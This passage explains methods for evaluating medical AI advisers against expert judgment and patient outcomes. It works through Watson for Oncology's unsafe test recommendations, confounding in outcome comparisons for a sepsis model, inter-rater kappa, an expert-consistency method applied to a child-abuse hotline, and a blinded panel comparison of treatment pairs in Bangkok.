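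Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and never reached real patients. It defended using invented cases on the grounds that old records don't always reflect the newest treatments. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) also says that no patients were harmed. Still, an agreement rate would have been a poor way to detect such an error, because a dangerous recommendation lowers the rate no more than a disagreement over two equally good drugs does.

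### Better outcomes when physicians happened to agree

Evaluators can combine agreement with outcomes by checking whether patients did better when their treatment matched the advice. The AI Clinician, a 2018 model, recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the model would have recommended.

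Differences in how ill the patients were could produce this pattern even if the advice were worthless. Suppose an adviser recommends a low dose for everyone, and the dose makes no difference to survival. Physicians usually give mild cases a low dose and severe cases a high one.

| | Dose matched the advice | Dose differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 900 died (10%) | 10 of 100 died (10%) |
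| Severe cases | 120 of 300 died (40%) | 280 of 700 died (40%) |
| All cases | 210 of 1,200 died (18%) | 290 of 800 died (36%) |

Following the advice seems to halve mortality, but the pattern would hardly change if the advice were harmful. If the low dose raised mortality in severe cases from 40% to 45%, 19% of the matched patients would die, still far fewer than the 36% of the others. A real model varies the dose it recommends, but the same pattern can appear if doctors' doses vary more for the sickest patients, because patients given doses far above or below the recommendation then tend to be those who were already likely to die.

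An evaluator can check for this by repeating the comparison with a crude rule, such as always giving the lowest dose. If patients also did best when their treatment matched the crude rule, the pattern is not evidence for the model. Off-policy estimators can adjust for severity, but only to the extent that it was recorded. The same problem affects studies of agreement and survival, such as *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a retrospective study of patients with stomach cancer.

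### Ratings by specialists

A language model's advice may run to several paragraphs and contain no single choice to compare with an expert's. Evaluators can instead ask specialists to rate the whole answer or to write a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A rubric makes the experts' standards explicit and lets other people apply them. It still measures agreement with experts, because an answer earns points for matching what the rubric's writers believe is right.

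The raters also need to agree with each other, and a raw percentage can exaggerate how far they do. Suppose two physicians each approve 90% of answers. If they approved answers at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover. If they actually agree 88% of the time, it is

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33,$$

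which is much less impressive than 88%.

The two Penda studies in Nairobi collected both ratings and patient outcomes. Physicians rated the care and the alerts favourably, but neither study found a significant improvement in outcomes. The ratings may still have been right, since clinicians often didn't follow the alerts and the later trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. But nobody could have estimated from the ratings how many patients the tool would help.

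### When consistent experts are worth copying

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views separately and have learned from the results of earlier decisions. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but a child-abuse hotline worker who decides not to investigate a call may never learn whether the child was safe. Experts can therefore be consistently wrong about the options whose outcomes are missing.

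De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied such a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's model predicts whether an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. Hotline workers look for any child at risk, including children who could be protected by other kinds of help. The paper's method learns from the workers' decisions when the workers are consistent, and from recorded outcomes otherwise.

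Usually only one worker has judged each call, so the researchers can't measure consistency directly. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions. If the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95% for a certain kind of call, the workers have probably treated such calls alike. But one worker may have taken nearly all the calls of that kind, for example by working nights. So the researchers estimate, for each worker, how much the prediction would change if that worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They exclude cases where the prediction depends heavily on one or a few workers.

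They tested the method on 46,544 calls from before the county introduced its model. They checked it against two outcomes kept out of the training data: whether the investigator found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. Among the calls each model rated riskiest, the combined model found more of both kinds of case than a model trained only on removals, and it predicted removals about as well. This check covers only calls that somebody investigated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* had earlier tested a similar idea and found little change on the hotline data, because few decisions *not* to investigate were predictable enough to copy.

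In simulations with real emergency-room measurements, the method failed when all the experts consistently made the same mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. In one version, the experts wrongly turned away 72% of one group but judged everyone else very accurately. The combined model had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on outcomes alone and 0.43 for one trained on the experts' decisions alone. It avoided the experts' mistake because they didn't make it consistently enough for the model to copy. The combined model also did slightly better than the outcomes-only model when half of the experts turned away every woman. When all of them did, its AUC fell to 0.60.

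Records of decisions can't show whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects people from different groups before and after adding the experts' decisions. In a simulation where every expert turned away all women, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points. It also shifted by 10 to 21 points in the biased simulations where the method still worked, so a shift is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a problem.

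### Judging only the disagreements

As with the judge and the PSA in Dane County, the difference in accuracy between an adviser and an expert comes entirely from the cases where they disagree:

$$x - e = (\text{share where only the adviser is right}) - (\text{share where only the expert is right}).$$

If they agree in 93% of cases, an evaluator can compare them by studying the other 7%.

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, compared 313 pairs of treatments at a hospital in Bangkok. Each pair contained a treatment Watson recommended and the one the patient's clinician had chosen without seeing Watson's advice. In 166 pairs, the treatments were identical. A panel of oncologists from the hospital judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

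| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, clinician's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the clinician's acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson's treatment was unacceptable in 75 of these pairs and the clinician's in 47. Across all 313 pairs, Watson's rate of acceptable treatments was about 9 percentage points lower (28 / 313). The paper's conclusion that Watson's options were "generally consistent" with oncologists' recommendations is fair but doesn't convey this difference.

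The panel's notes also give reasons for some of the verdicts, which an agreement rate can't do. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended a chemotherapy drug that the panel considered too toxic at that age. For another lung cancer patient, the panel preferred Watson's drug because it thought the clinician's was less effective.

The comparison may have favoured the clinicians, because the panel worked at their hospital and defined "acceptable" as following the hospital's practices. IBM funded the study. Nobody reviewed the 166 identical pairs, so the study can't show how often Watson and the clinicians made the same mistake. Such mistakes matter to patients even though they don't affect the comparison.

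Blinding the panel takes care. Suwanvecho and colleagues left out some cases with several Watson recommendations, because repeated comparisons for the same patient might have revealed which treatment was Watson's. With a language model, the wording could reveal the source, so an evaluator should put both recommendations into the same format before the panel sees them.

A blinded panel still gives only an opinion, and following the patients afterwards shows outcomes only for the treatments they received. If a panel finds both treatments acceptable, a hospital could choose between them at random, with the patient's consent, and compare the results across patients. In Bangkok, the panel found both acceptable in 53 of the 313 pairs (17%). Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% would take about 770 such cases, so if 17% of cases qualified, the hospital would have to screen about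 4,500.
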